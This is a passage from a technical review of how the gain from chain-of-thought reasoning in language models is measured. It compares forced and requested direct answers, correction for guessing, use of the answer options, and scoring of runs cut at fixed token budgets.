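*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example of forced answers from a model's own trace. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question asks how old the elder, Allen, will be in ten years. With no reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered 99, which is Allen's age now, so it had only failed to add the ten years. After 256 tokens of its own trace it answered 112, after 384 tokens 119, and from 512 tokens onward 109, the correct answer. The early answers came from the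 model's own computation, and for a while a longer trace made them worse.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced answers after every sentence of three models' own traces on MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA Diamond. They located the sentence at which the model's confidence in its forced answer rose most, and found that its position depended more on the model than on the benchmark. Across the benchmarks, it came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B.

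However, Scalena and colleagues left out every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their result applies to questions on which reasoning is already known to help. This excludes questions the model can answer from memory, which probably account for much of the difference between MMLU-Pro and AIME, and between MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond in the work of Boppana and colleagues.

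### Recall, format and difficulty

The reasoning trace adds little on a benchmark that mostly tests recall. Ariel and colleagues measured a median gain from reasoning of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA's factual questions, far less than on mathematics. But whether a question tests recall also depends on the model, because one model may recall an answer that another has to work out.

The format of the answer also matters, for requested answers as well as forced ones. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six models in various ways not to think and checked whether they still wrote out reasoning. The models did so least often on yes-or-no questions, more often on multiple-choice questions and most often on open-ended ones. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned in 99.9% of its open-ended replies. When Lei and colleagues added candidate answers to the same questions,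 the models gave only an answer much more often, so harder subjects don't fully explain the pattern. Requested answers are therefore likely to understate the gain from reasoning most on open-ended benchmarks.

Reasoning can improve accuracy only slightly when a benchmark is very easy or very hard for the model. If a model gets 95% of forced answers right, reasoning can add at most five percentage points, and if the problems are too hard for it even with reasoning, there may be no gain at all. Qwen3-0.6B solves 8% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with its full reasoning, so its gain there cannot exceed eight points, while Qwen3-1.7B's could be as large as 62.

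Harder questions also take more tokens, which complicates comparisons at a fixed number of tokens. Dong and colleagues measured how many tokens a model needed before its forced answer became correct and stayed correct. They tested two Qwen3 models on both benchmarks. Among the questions these models answered correctly with full reasoning, the slowest tenth needed at least 2,048 or 3,072 tokens on MMLU-Pro, depending on the model, and at least 5,835 or 7,524 on GPQA Diamond. The average trace was also more than twice as long on GPQA Diamond, so cutting traces at the same percentage of their length would probably make the two benchmarks look much more alike.

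### Correcting for guessing

A model that guesses at random scores 25% with four options and 10% with ten, so the same accuracy means different things on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The usual correction, for k options, is

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing then scores 0 on average and a perfect result scores 1. An accuracy of 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33 with four options and (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.44 with ten. When the number of options varies, the evaluator can apply the formula to each question and average the results, as *MuseBench* (2026) does. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, uses an equivalent rule that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one.

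The correction can change which benchmark shows the larger gain. Here it is applied to the scores that Ballon and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-120B with no trace and with the full trace:

| Benchmark | Score | No trace | Full trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | Accuracy | 42.3% | 73.1% | 30.8 points |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | Accuracy | 46.4% | 79.4% | 33.0 points |
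| GPQA Diamond | Corrected | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | Corrected | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

Reasoning seems to help slightly more on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA Diamond before the scores are corrected for guessing. The correction reverses this order because lucky guesses had raised the GPQA Diamond score for answers given without a reasoning trace.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others scores 50%, which the formula converts to 0.33 even if the model never knows the answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimated how much eliminating options raises scores. They pooled the options of several questions into one list, so that ruling out a few poor options no longer helped much, and had the models answer directly,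 with thinking off or at its lowest setting.

On MMLU-Pro, pooling the options from three questions at a time lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 42.6% to 25.0%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 89.8% to 88.6%. Some of the smaller model's loss comes from having 30 options to guess among, but its score corrected for guessing also fell, from 0.36 to 0.22. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B lost 11.6 points, no more than the lower chance of a lucky guess would produce. Direct answers can thus benefit from the options too, especially in weaker models.

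### Reasoning with the options in view

Suppose a question asks which number x satisfies 3^x + x = 30 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that doesn't know how to solve such an equation can still try each option and find that 27 + 3 = 30. This is easy if the model can write out its work before answering, but a forced answer leaves no room for that. On a multiple-choice test, then, the gain from reasoning can come from checking the options as well as from solving the problem.

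*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Only part of this gain came from models working out an answer independently and then choosing the closest option, which happened on about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them.

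Raman and colleagues define exploitation as the benefit from options beyond guessing. If A_MC is accuracy with options and A_FT accuracy without them, then

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

An invented example shows what exploitation does to the reasoning gain on questions with four options:

| | Forced answer | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No options | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Options, used only for guessing | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
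| Options, also used in reasoning | 40% | 90% | 50 points |

Guessing alone would shrink the gain from 40 points to 30, because it corrects more of the forced answers. If the model also checks the options while it reasons, the gain grows to 50 points. Checking the options adds (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 points. Correcting for guessing doesn't remove this effect, since the corrected gain is 67 points, compared with 40 on the version without options.

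The measured difference of 30 to 40 points probably overstates exploitation of the answer options. Raman and colleagues scored the open answers with a program that looked for a matching number, formula or short text, so it may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. They tried to limit this problem by removing questions that the program could not grade. When the model was given options, it only had to answer with a letter, so its wording did not matter.

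When the models saw only the options and not the question, reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than the others. Replacing an option with "none of the above" reduced the gap to 5.3 points. Using harder wrong options was a less reliable remedy. On both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, most models still beat chance from the options alone, and reasoning models did so by a wider margin.

Other researchers found that reasoning helps less when only the options are visible. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) compared 12 models on three benchmarks. Reasoning raised accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when the models saw the whole question and in 15 when they saw only the options. In some traces the models relied on superficial cues, but in many they recalled relevant facts or tried to reconstruct the missing question. *Gated Against One Model, Open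 to the Next* (2026) reports that, on 400 legal questions, prompting one model to reason raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question and from 34.3% to 38.8% without it. The second increase could be due to chance.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that reasoning models mainly infer the answer from the options. They are much weaker evidence about whether models check the options, because a model can't try them in an equation it hasn't seen.

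Answer options can also make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it is, as they did on *HiToM*, a test of what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that removing the options substantially raised the scores of reasoning models but lowered the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%.

Since the effect can go either way, an evaluator should measure it on each benchmark. If a program can grade the replies, the simplest way is to run both forced answers and free generation without options. Otherwise, the evaluator can have an open-weight model reason about the question without the options, then show them and force a letter only once the trace is complete. The model can still guess or pick the nearest option, but it cannot try the options one by one in writing.

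## Does the way the direct answer is obtained change which models seem to gain from reasoning?

Ariel and colleagues measured how much 29 open-weight models gained from reasoning, once relative to requested direct answers and once relative to forced ones. In about a fifth of the pairs of models, the one that gained more by one measure gained less by the other.

This may help explain why researchers disagree about which models benefit. Early work found that reasoning helped large models and hurt small ones. The Wharton researchers later found that it most helped models that don't reason unless told to, which are often older or smaller. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons of prompting methods, such as chain-of-thought, that included a direct answer. In 16, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in that answer. The other four gave the model a cue such as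 "The answer is" or compared the probabilities of the options.

A requested answer can be a sound baseline if someone checks that the model answered directly. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, told 14 models to answer immediately and adjusted the prompts until they did. They recorded where in the reply the answer began, and the average was under 60 characters for nearly every model and dataset, which leaves little room for reasoning. Their main conclusion, that reasoning helps mostly with mathematics and logic, holds under either baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning helped with algorithmic tasks more than with language tasks, by 14.5 points against requested answers and 18.2 against forced ones. Comparisons between models depend more on the baseline, because some models are much more likely than others to reason without being asked.

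### The experiment

The 29 models have up to 35 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Ariel and colleagues switched off any built-in reasoning mode. They had each model answer every question in the same three ways as the question about Remmy: with reasoning, as a requested answer and as a forced answer.

The researchers used all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, the 398 in MATH-500 with numeric answers, questions from 25 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. The BIG-Bench Hard results exclude one model. The researchers ran HotpotQA only after analysing the other three benchmarks, to test their findings.

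Small changes in a prompt can change a score, so each model's gain is an average over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, which varied in the wording of the instructions, the separators and other surface features. Another 24 draws were held out to test decisions based on the first set. The whole experiment was repeated on six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, answered 100 questions from each benchmark, and then all 398 MATH-500 questions under eight of the templates.

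The results below count only correct answers in the required box, except those marked as content-scored, which also count correct answers in other forms.

### Counting long answers

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the usual limit for a forced answer. They define w as the share of a model's requested answers that are long. An evaluator can measure w by counting tokens, without knowing the right answers. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

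A long answer may just restate the question without any reasoning. To check for reasoning, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 2,525 requested answers and look for any step towards the answer that the question didn't already state. Its labels matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters matched each other. At most 1% of short answers contained such a step. The last column below is the product of the other two, which gives a rough share of all requested answers that contained reasoning.

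| Benchmark | Average w | Long answers with reasoning | All answers with reasoning, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | 27% |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 44% | 14% |

So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons, and on BIG-Bench Hard it is more than twice the real figure.

Long requested answers were much more accurate than forced answers to the same questions. On MATH-500, 38.0% of the long answers were right, compared with 17.7% when models were forced to answer and 46.9% when they were told to reason. Short requested answers were slightly less accurate than forced ones, at 24.3% against 27.9%. Models also wrote long answers somewhat more often on questions that were hard for the other models. A baseline of requested answers therefore includes a good part of the benefit of reasoning, which it is supposed to leave out, and includes more of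 it on harder questions.

### Rewording one sentence

Models that reason without being asked to might differ from the others in many ways, so comparing models can't prove that the reasoning raised their scores. Ariel and colleagues therefore changed how often the same model reasoned. They wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer and reran both mathematics benchmarks with each version.

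For 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, w differed by at least 20 percentage points between wordings. In every case, the model's requested accuracy rose with w, while its forced accuracy stayed about the same. Because the model and the questions stay the same, this is much stronger evidence than the comparison between models.

The wording also changed which models seemed to benefit from reasoning. On GSM8K, switching from one wording to another reversed the order of gains for 13% of model pairs when the baseline was a requested answer, and for 1% when it was a forced answer.

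When the prompt gave no instruction about working, every model answered at length on GSM8K (w was 100%), and switching from requested to forced answers reversed 49.8% of pairs. The strictest prompt, which forbade any working "under any circumstances", lowered w only to 33%, and the switch still reversed 16.3% of pairs.

### Models that change places

With the standard prompts, switching the baseline reversed which model gained more from reasoning in 83 of 406 pairs on GSM8K, 84 of 406 on MATH-500 and 68 of 378 on BIG-Bench Hard, or 18% to 21% of pairs. Changing the template reversed only 4% to 8%. Some of the reversals matter little because the models' gains were nearly equal. But on MATH-500, the two models' gains differed by more than five points under both baselines in 314 pairs, and 50 of those pairs still changed order.

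Two of the larger models show how it happens. These are their content-scored results on GSM8K:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Requested answer | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Forced answer | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Long requested answers (w) | 41% | 0.3% |
| Gain over requested answers | 38.8 points | 40.4 points |
| Gain over forced answers | 60.6 points | 40.6 points |

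Mistral Large 3 and the Llama model look equally good when asked for the answer alone. But Mistral Large 3 almost always gives a short answer, while the Llama model writes a long one two times in five. When both are limited to a few words, the Llama model falls 22 points behind, and its gain from reasoning becomes much larger than Mistral's.

Lei and colleagues provide independent evidence from two Qwen3 models. They told both to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model gave only an answer 93% of the time and scored 44.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model never gave only an answer, and scored 90.0%. Treating both scores as direct-answer scores would make the smaller model seem twice as good at answering without reasoning.

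The next table averages their results on GSM8K and MATH. The forced answers come from a sample of the questions, so the gains over them are approximate.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Told to reason step by step | 79.4% | 83.4% |
| Requested answer | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| Forced answer | 18.6% | 33.6% |
| Gain over requested answers | −0.4 points | 28.1 points |
| Gain over forced answers | 60.8 points | 49.8 points |

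Reasoning seems useless to the smaller model when compared with requested answers, but that model gains more than the larger one when the comparison is with forced answers. Lei and colleagues set no tight limit on the forced replies, and in 99% of them Qwen3-4B filled the box and then reasoned. They scored only the first box, so this later reasoning didn't affect the score.

Training can also change how much a model reasons when it isn't asked to. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models with a switchable reasoning mode only partly suppress reasoning when the mode is off. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), much of what such models gain from reinforcement learning with the mode off comes from reasoning that leaks into their replies. A new version of a model could therefore score higher when asked to answer directly, and seem to need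 reasoning less, even if it is no better at answering without reasoning.

### The most accurate model

Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of all 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks, in all three conditions. It also reasoned without being asked to more than most of the models did. On the 398 MATH-500 questions, 79% of its requested answers were long. Claude Opus 5 read 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers to mathematics questions and found reasoning in all of them.

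Reasoning raised its accuracy on those 398 questions by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 over its forced ones. The larger gain suggests that even a model this strong needs to write out its reasoning, and that it was already doing so in its requested answers, which would make the smaller gain misleading on its own.

The results on 100 questions per benchmark show where the choice of baseline matters. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, and w on HotpotQA uses a 64-token cutoff.

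| Qwen4-Max | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 96.3% | 98.9% | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| Requested answer | 94.9% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Forced answer | 90.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| Long requested answers (w) | 76% | 76% | 39% | 1% |
| Gain over requested answers | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Gain over forced answers | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.0 |

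### Do stronger models gain more?

Ariel and colleagues fitted a line through the 29 models to see how the gain from reasoning changes with accuracy on the direct answer. On MATH-500, 10 points more accuracy on forced answers was associated with a gain from reasoning that was 10.7 points larger. With requested answers, the difference was only 0.3 points. On GSM8K, stronger models gained more when the gain was measured against forced answers and less when it was measured against requested ones, though neither slope is clearly different from zero by itself.

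Part of this contrast comes from measuring strength in two ways. With requested accuracy as the measure of strength for both gains, the MATH-500 figures were 5.9 and 0.3 points. With the Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside score that combines many benchmarks, stronger models gained more under both baselines, and the difference between the baselines was clear only on BIG-Bench Hard. Requested answers seem to shrink the measured advantage of stronger models, but it is unclear by how much.

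The older claim that larger models gain more from reasoning also depends on how the direct answer is obtained. The researchers compared models of different sizes within eight series, each from one developer and one generation. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven of the eight series when measured against requested answers, but in only four when measured against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six series against requested answers and in all eight against forced ones. So using requested answers as the baseline doesn't always make larger models seem to gain less.

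### Examples that stop a model from reasoning

The choice of baseline also affects research on other prompting methods. In five-shot prompting, the evaluator puts five example questions before the real one, here with their answers but no working. On GSM8K, this lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points with requested answers and raised it by 2.87 points with forced answers.

This is probably because the models copied the examples. Five examples with bare answers cut w from 43.7% to 4.0%, so models that had been working out their requested answers mostly stopped. The loss from dropping that reasoning was larger than any benefit from the examples. Forced answers contain no reasoning, so the small benefit of the examples was visible there.

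On BIG-Bench Hard, five-shot prompting appeared to raise accuracy by 21.72 points when answers had to be in the requested format, but by only 1.42 points when they were scored on content. Most of the apparent gain came from the models learning from the examples to put their answers in a box.

### Correcting for long answers

An evaluator who has only forced answers can use w to estimate what the gain over requested answers would have been. Let C be accuracy with reasoning, F forced accuracy and R requested accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as answers with reasoning, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

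R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

The gain over requested answers is C − R. Substituting for R gives

C − R = C − w × C − (1 − w) × F = (1 − w)(C − F)

Ariel and colleagues call this the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w is 0.79 and C − F is 16.0, so the corrected gain is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, compared with a measured gain of 2.7. For Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, the corrected gain is 0.586 × 60.6 = 35.5 points, compared with a measured gain of 38.8. Mistral Large 3 stays at about 40, so the correction restores the order these two models had with requested answers.

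The derivation also assumes that reasoning helps equally on the questions a model answers at length and on those it answers briefly, which is doubtful because models write more on harder questions. The assumption about long answers is also only roughly true. In the MATH-500 results above, forced answers scored 17.7%, long answers 38.0% and full reasoning 46.9%, so long answers closed about 70% of the gap between forced answers and full reasoning.

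Even so, the correction works well on mathematics. Measured against the order given by requested answers, the forced gains put 84 pairs of models in the wrong order on MATH-500 before correction and 24 after. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only with content scoring.

The correction is sensitive to the cutoff. With a cutoff of 8 tokens instead of 16, the corrected gains were wrong for 115 GSM8K pairs, which is worse than no correction. With 32 tokens, they were wrong for only 21. A cutoff of 16 is reasonable because it matches the limit on forced answers, but it isn't the best for every benchmark.

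The correction failed on HotpotQA, leaving 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 without it (content-scored). The answers there are often long names, so a reply can pass 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the replies over 16 tokens contained any. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens doesn't solve this, because it catches only 13% of the replies that contain reasoning. Reasoning also adds so little on HotpotQA that small differences between the baselines can reorder the models.

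The measure would also be misleading for a commercial model that generates its reasoning in a hidden block, unless the evaluator counted the hidden tokens. The researchers confirmed that the provider had billed no reasoning tokens for Qwen4-Max.

### Which baseline to use

A company that will instruct its model to give only the answer should use that same instruction for the baseline when it measures the gain from reasoning. Any reasoning the model adds despite the instruction belongs in the baseline, because users will get it too. The result applies to the exact wording the company uses and may not hold if the prompt changes.

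A forced answer is better for testing what a model can do without writing anything, although starting the model's reply for it can affect the answer.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the clearest example among the 29 models. When asked for a direct answer, it wrote a long one for only 4% of MATH-500 questions, so its requested and forced scores should have been close, but it scored 36.2% when asked and 50.7% when forced (content-scored). Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the larger models, also did about ten points better when forced. The cause is unclear. A lack of reasoning can't explain the lower requested scores, because forcing allows less reasoning than asking does, and content scoring should have removed most of the effect of format. Leaving out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowers the share of reversed pairs only slightly, to between 17% and 18%.

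Forcing can also prevent a model from giving an answer it would otherwise get right. When Lei and colleagues opened an answer box for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model left it empty, didn't close it or put something unreadable in it in 33% of replies. The three Qwen3 models did this in only two of about 17,000 replies. In one reply, DeepSeek left the box empty and then correctly wrote that Hawaii is a state and not a territory. A low forced score for DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that it can't answer the questions.

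If a model writes few long answers, its forced and requested scores should be similar, and a large difference is a reason to suspect the prefix or the scoring. An evaluator who can force answers should therefore measure both scores and publish w with them. The flagship models that can't be forced can be scored only on requested answers.

### What a wrong choice costs

Ariel and colleagues imagine a team that can use reasoning for only a third of its models and wants to choose those that gain most. The team ranks its models in a small trial. If the trial uses forced answers but the team then runs its models with a request for the answer alone, it may pick the wrong third. The table shows how many points per chosen model the team loses, compared with running the trial under the baseline it will use.

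| Benchmark | Trial forced, use requested | Trial requested, use forced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.80 | 2.42 to 3.00 |
| MATH-500 | 13.08 | 2.42 to 3.00 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.98 | 2.42 to 3.00 |
| HotpotQA (content-scored) | 0.45 | 1.68 |

The best possible third would gain 56.01 points per model from reasoning on MATH-500, so the 13.08 points lost through the mistake are nearly a quarter of the benefit. Without Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loss falls to 9.58 points. The correction recovers most of the loss, and measuring answer lengths on 50 questions is enough to estimate w on mathematics.

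However, the loss depends heavily on what the team is deciding. Few teams have to ration reasoning among 29 models. A team might instead turn reasoning on for any model that gains more than five points from it. The two baselines then led to different decisions for only 7% to 12% of models on the three main benchmarks, because most models gain far more than five points with either baseline. A team that used forced answers in the trial and requested ones afterwards lost at most 0.41 points per model, and a team that did the opposite lost at most 1.57.

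A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can split its trial. In a trial of 100 questions, it scores 50 direct answers as requested answers and the other 50 as forced ones. The estimated gain is then roughly

C − (R + F) / 2

For Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, this gives 95.1 − (56.4 + 34.5) / 2 = 49.7 points, and for Mistral Large 3 it gives 40.5. The team would therefore choose Llama, which would gain 1.6 points less from reasoning than Mistral if the team later used requested answers, but 20 points more if it used forced answers.

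The split trial takes no more model calls than an ordinary one. Ariel and colleagues judged each kind of trial by its loss under the baseline that was worse for it, and the split trial had the smallest loss on all four benchmarks. On GSM8K it lost 1.83 points, against 2.78 for the better of the two ordinary trials. The gap was smaller on HotpotQA, where the correction had failed, with losses of 1.74 and 1.92 points.

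## How can runs be compared when one finishes before the other?

An evaluator can compare two models, or two settings of one model, by stopping both after the same number of reasoning tokens. But at most cutoffs some runs have already finished and others haven't, so the evaluator compares finished answers with forced ones.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, give an example with three runs of Qwen3-8B on one problem, which asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One run gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip while testing 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096. Here is how the same runs look at three horizons:

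| Horizon | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 3 | None finished |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 3,500 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The model loses no right answers between 2,000 and 3,500 tokens, but accuracy among finished runs halves solely because the group of finished runs changes.

### Which runs are left

Leaving out long runs can raise a score without any change in the model. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports 73.2% accuracy on AIME 2024 with every run counted, and 82.9% after dropping the 38.6% of runs with outputs longer than 10,000 words. These figures imply that the dropped runs were right about 58% of the time. If the evaluator counted them as failures instead, accuracy would be about 51%.

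Looking only at unfinished runs is just as misleading. Carlon and colleagues stopped runs at several horizons on GPQA Diamond and on 500 MMLU-Pro questions sampled across subjects. They kept the model's own answer if a run had finished and forced one if it hadn't. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro. The accuracy of finished runs can be calculated from the other columns.

| Horizon | Still reasoning | Finished runs right | Unfinished runs right when forced | All runs right |
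|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 100% | – | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 80.6% | 92% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 31.0% | 80% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 5.8% | 78% | 51.7% | 76.6% |
| Full traces | 0% | 76.8% | – | 76.8% |

Overall accuracy rises by 26 points, even though forced accuracy among unfinished runs stays near 50% and accuracy among finished runs falls. It rises because runs keep moving from the unfinished group, where about half the answers are right, to the finished group, where about four fifths are. An evaluator who saw only the unfinished runs might conclude that 8,000 tokens of reasoning had not improved accuracy.

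The longest runs tend to be on the harder questions. Based on the full-trace score, runs still going at 2,048 tokens eventually gave the right answer about 70% of the time, and those still going at 8,192 tokens did so about 55% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues found that in all ten models they tested on competition mathematics, the rate at which unfinished runs reach a right answer rose early and then declined. Some runs still reach a right answer after the peak, so the peak isn't necessarily the best place to stop. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models mostly failed by finishing with a wrong answer, while the stronger Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models more often ran out of tokens. Discarding unfinished runs would therefore inflate the stronger models' scores most.

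Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients die before anyone can measure the outcome of a treatment. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) explains that comparing only the survivors does not give a causal effect. Statisticians often estimate the effect among patients who would survive under either treatment, but *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) points out that this group can change as follow-up gets longer. Evaluators of language models have an advantage because they can run the same question under both settings, whereas a patient usually gets only one treatment. They can therefore see on which questions both runs are unfinished.

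### Four quantities

Carlon and colleagues pair runs on the same question and measure four things. L is the number of reasoning tokens a run uses before it finishes, and B is the horizon.

Correct completion by the deadline counts only finished runs with the right answer:

K(B) = 1 if L ≤ B and the model's own answer is right, otherwise 0

Accuracy when stopped also gives credit for forced answers:

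A(B) = 1 if the available answer is right, otherwise 0

The available answer is the model's own if L ≤ B and a forced one if L > B.

The difference among unfinished runs uses only pairs in which neither run has finished:

D(B) = average of (f₁ − f₂) over pairs with L₁ > B and L₂ > B

Here f₁ and f₂ are 1 if the forced answer from that run is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The last quantity is the probability the model gives to the right option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. Unlike the other three, it distinguishes a narrow miss from a confident mistake.

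K and A can differ widely. In ordinary Qwen3-14B runs on MMLU-Pro, K averaged 18.2% at 512 tokens and A averaged 59.7%. Both conventions are in current use. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) counts a run as correct only if it finished correctly within the budget. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) also reports scores with forced answers. In its longest runs, the evaluators pause the run every 8,192 tokens, force an answer from a copy, and then let the original continue.

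### Do the forced answers reflect the trace?

A and D are useful only if forced answers depend on what the model has worked out so far. Answers forced after complete traces almost always match the model's own answers, but that doesn't test answers forced after partial traces. Carlon and colleagues therefore replaced each partial trace with other text of the same length. The scores are averages over several horizons and both benchmarks.

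| Text before the forced answer | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own partial trace | 52% | 39% |
| The same tokens, shuffled | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens | 39% | 31% |
| A partial trace from another question | 34% | 21% |

Swapping in another question's trace lowered accuracy by about 18 points in both models, which is good evidence that the content of the trace matters. But this drop probably overstates how much the right trace contributes, because accuracy was lower with the swapped trace than with random tokens. Coherent reasoning about the wrong question seems to mislead the model. Compared with random tokens, the right trace raised accuracy by 13 points for Qwen3-14B and 8 for GPT-OSS-20B.

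They also wrote artificial traces for 96 questions. These contained no information about the answer except a statement of it, which came immediately in one version and after 64 tokens in the other. At a horizon of 64 tokens, forced accuracy was 100% with the early statement and 25% (chance level) with the late one. At 512 tokens, it was 100% with both. The method can evidently detect an answer stated in the trace, but this test doesn't show how well it detects one that the model has only partly worked out.

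### An instruction to be concise

Carlon and colleagues then tested whether a prompt could make Qwen3-14B answer sooner. The most successful wording was "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." They ran the model with this prompt eight times on each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions and paired each run with an ordinary one, for 4,000 pairs.

The instruction shortened the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. At 512 tokens, it raised correct completions from 18.2% to 31.9%, but accuracy when stopped rose much less, from 59.7% to 63.5%. Dividing the pairs by which runs had finished shows where these 3.8 points came from. Multiplying each group's share of the pairs by the difference in accuracy within it, then adding the results, gives the overall difference.

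| At 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Difference within the group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run finished | 61.9% | +4.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −7.5 points | −0.1 points |
| Both runs finished | 18.7% | −0.3 points | −0.1 points |

The large rise in correct completions adds little to accuracy because the ordinary runs, when forced to answer, could often get the right answer to the questions that only the concise runs finished. On those questions, the concise runs were right just 8.6 points more often than the ordinary runs' forced answers.

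About two thirds of the gain comes from pairs in which neither run had finished. Part of this share may come from the prompt, because the concise instruction was still there when the evaluators forced the answer. When they restored the ordinary prompt for both runs, the difference among unfinished pairs fell from 4.0 points to 2.7, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 5.0. So the unfinished concise traces still seem somewhat more useful at this point, although these pairs exclude the questions that either run finished quickly.

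The benefit fades at longer horizons. At 2,048 tokens, the concise runs still led by 7.6 points in correct completions, but by only 1.0 point in accuracy when stopped and 0.5 among unfinished pairs, and either of these two smaller leads could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, for which the researchers had not stored the original tokens, the concise instruction lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 2.1 points at 8,192 tokens and 2.7 at 16,384, and produced no clear gain on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens.

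A shorter trace doesn't guarantee an earlier answer. Carlon and colleagues also gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that stated a token limit and told it to choose a suitable strategy. This shortened typical traces by 12–17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same horizon. Changing the stated limit had little effect on trace length. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a stated limit of 16,384. Only 1.9% of runs stayed within the 512-token limit.

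### Low effort and high effort

The difference between finished and unfinished runs matters even more for GPT-OSS, whose low, medium and high effort settings change how long it reasons. For each low- or medium-effort run, Carlon and colleagues cut a high-effort run on the same question at the length where the lower-effort run finished, then forced an answer from both. If the high-effort run had finished sooner, they kept its whole trace.

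The lower effort setting scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher in all eight comparisons. For example, GPT-OSS-120B answered 75.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly after complete low-effort traces and 49.2% after high-effort traces cut to the same length. The lead was larger on open-ended mathematics problems, where the model had no options to guess from, at 33.5 to 42.0 points, but each setting was run only once.

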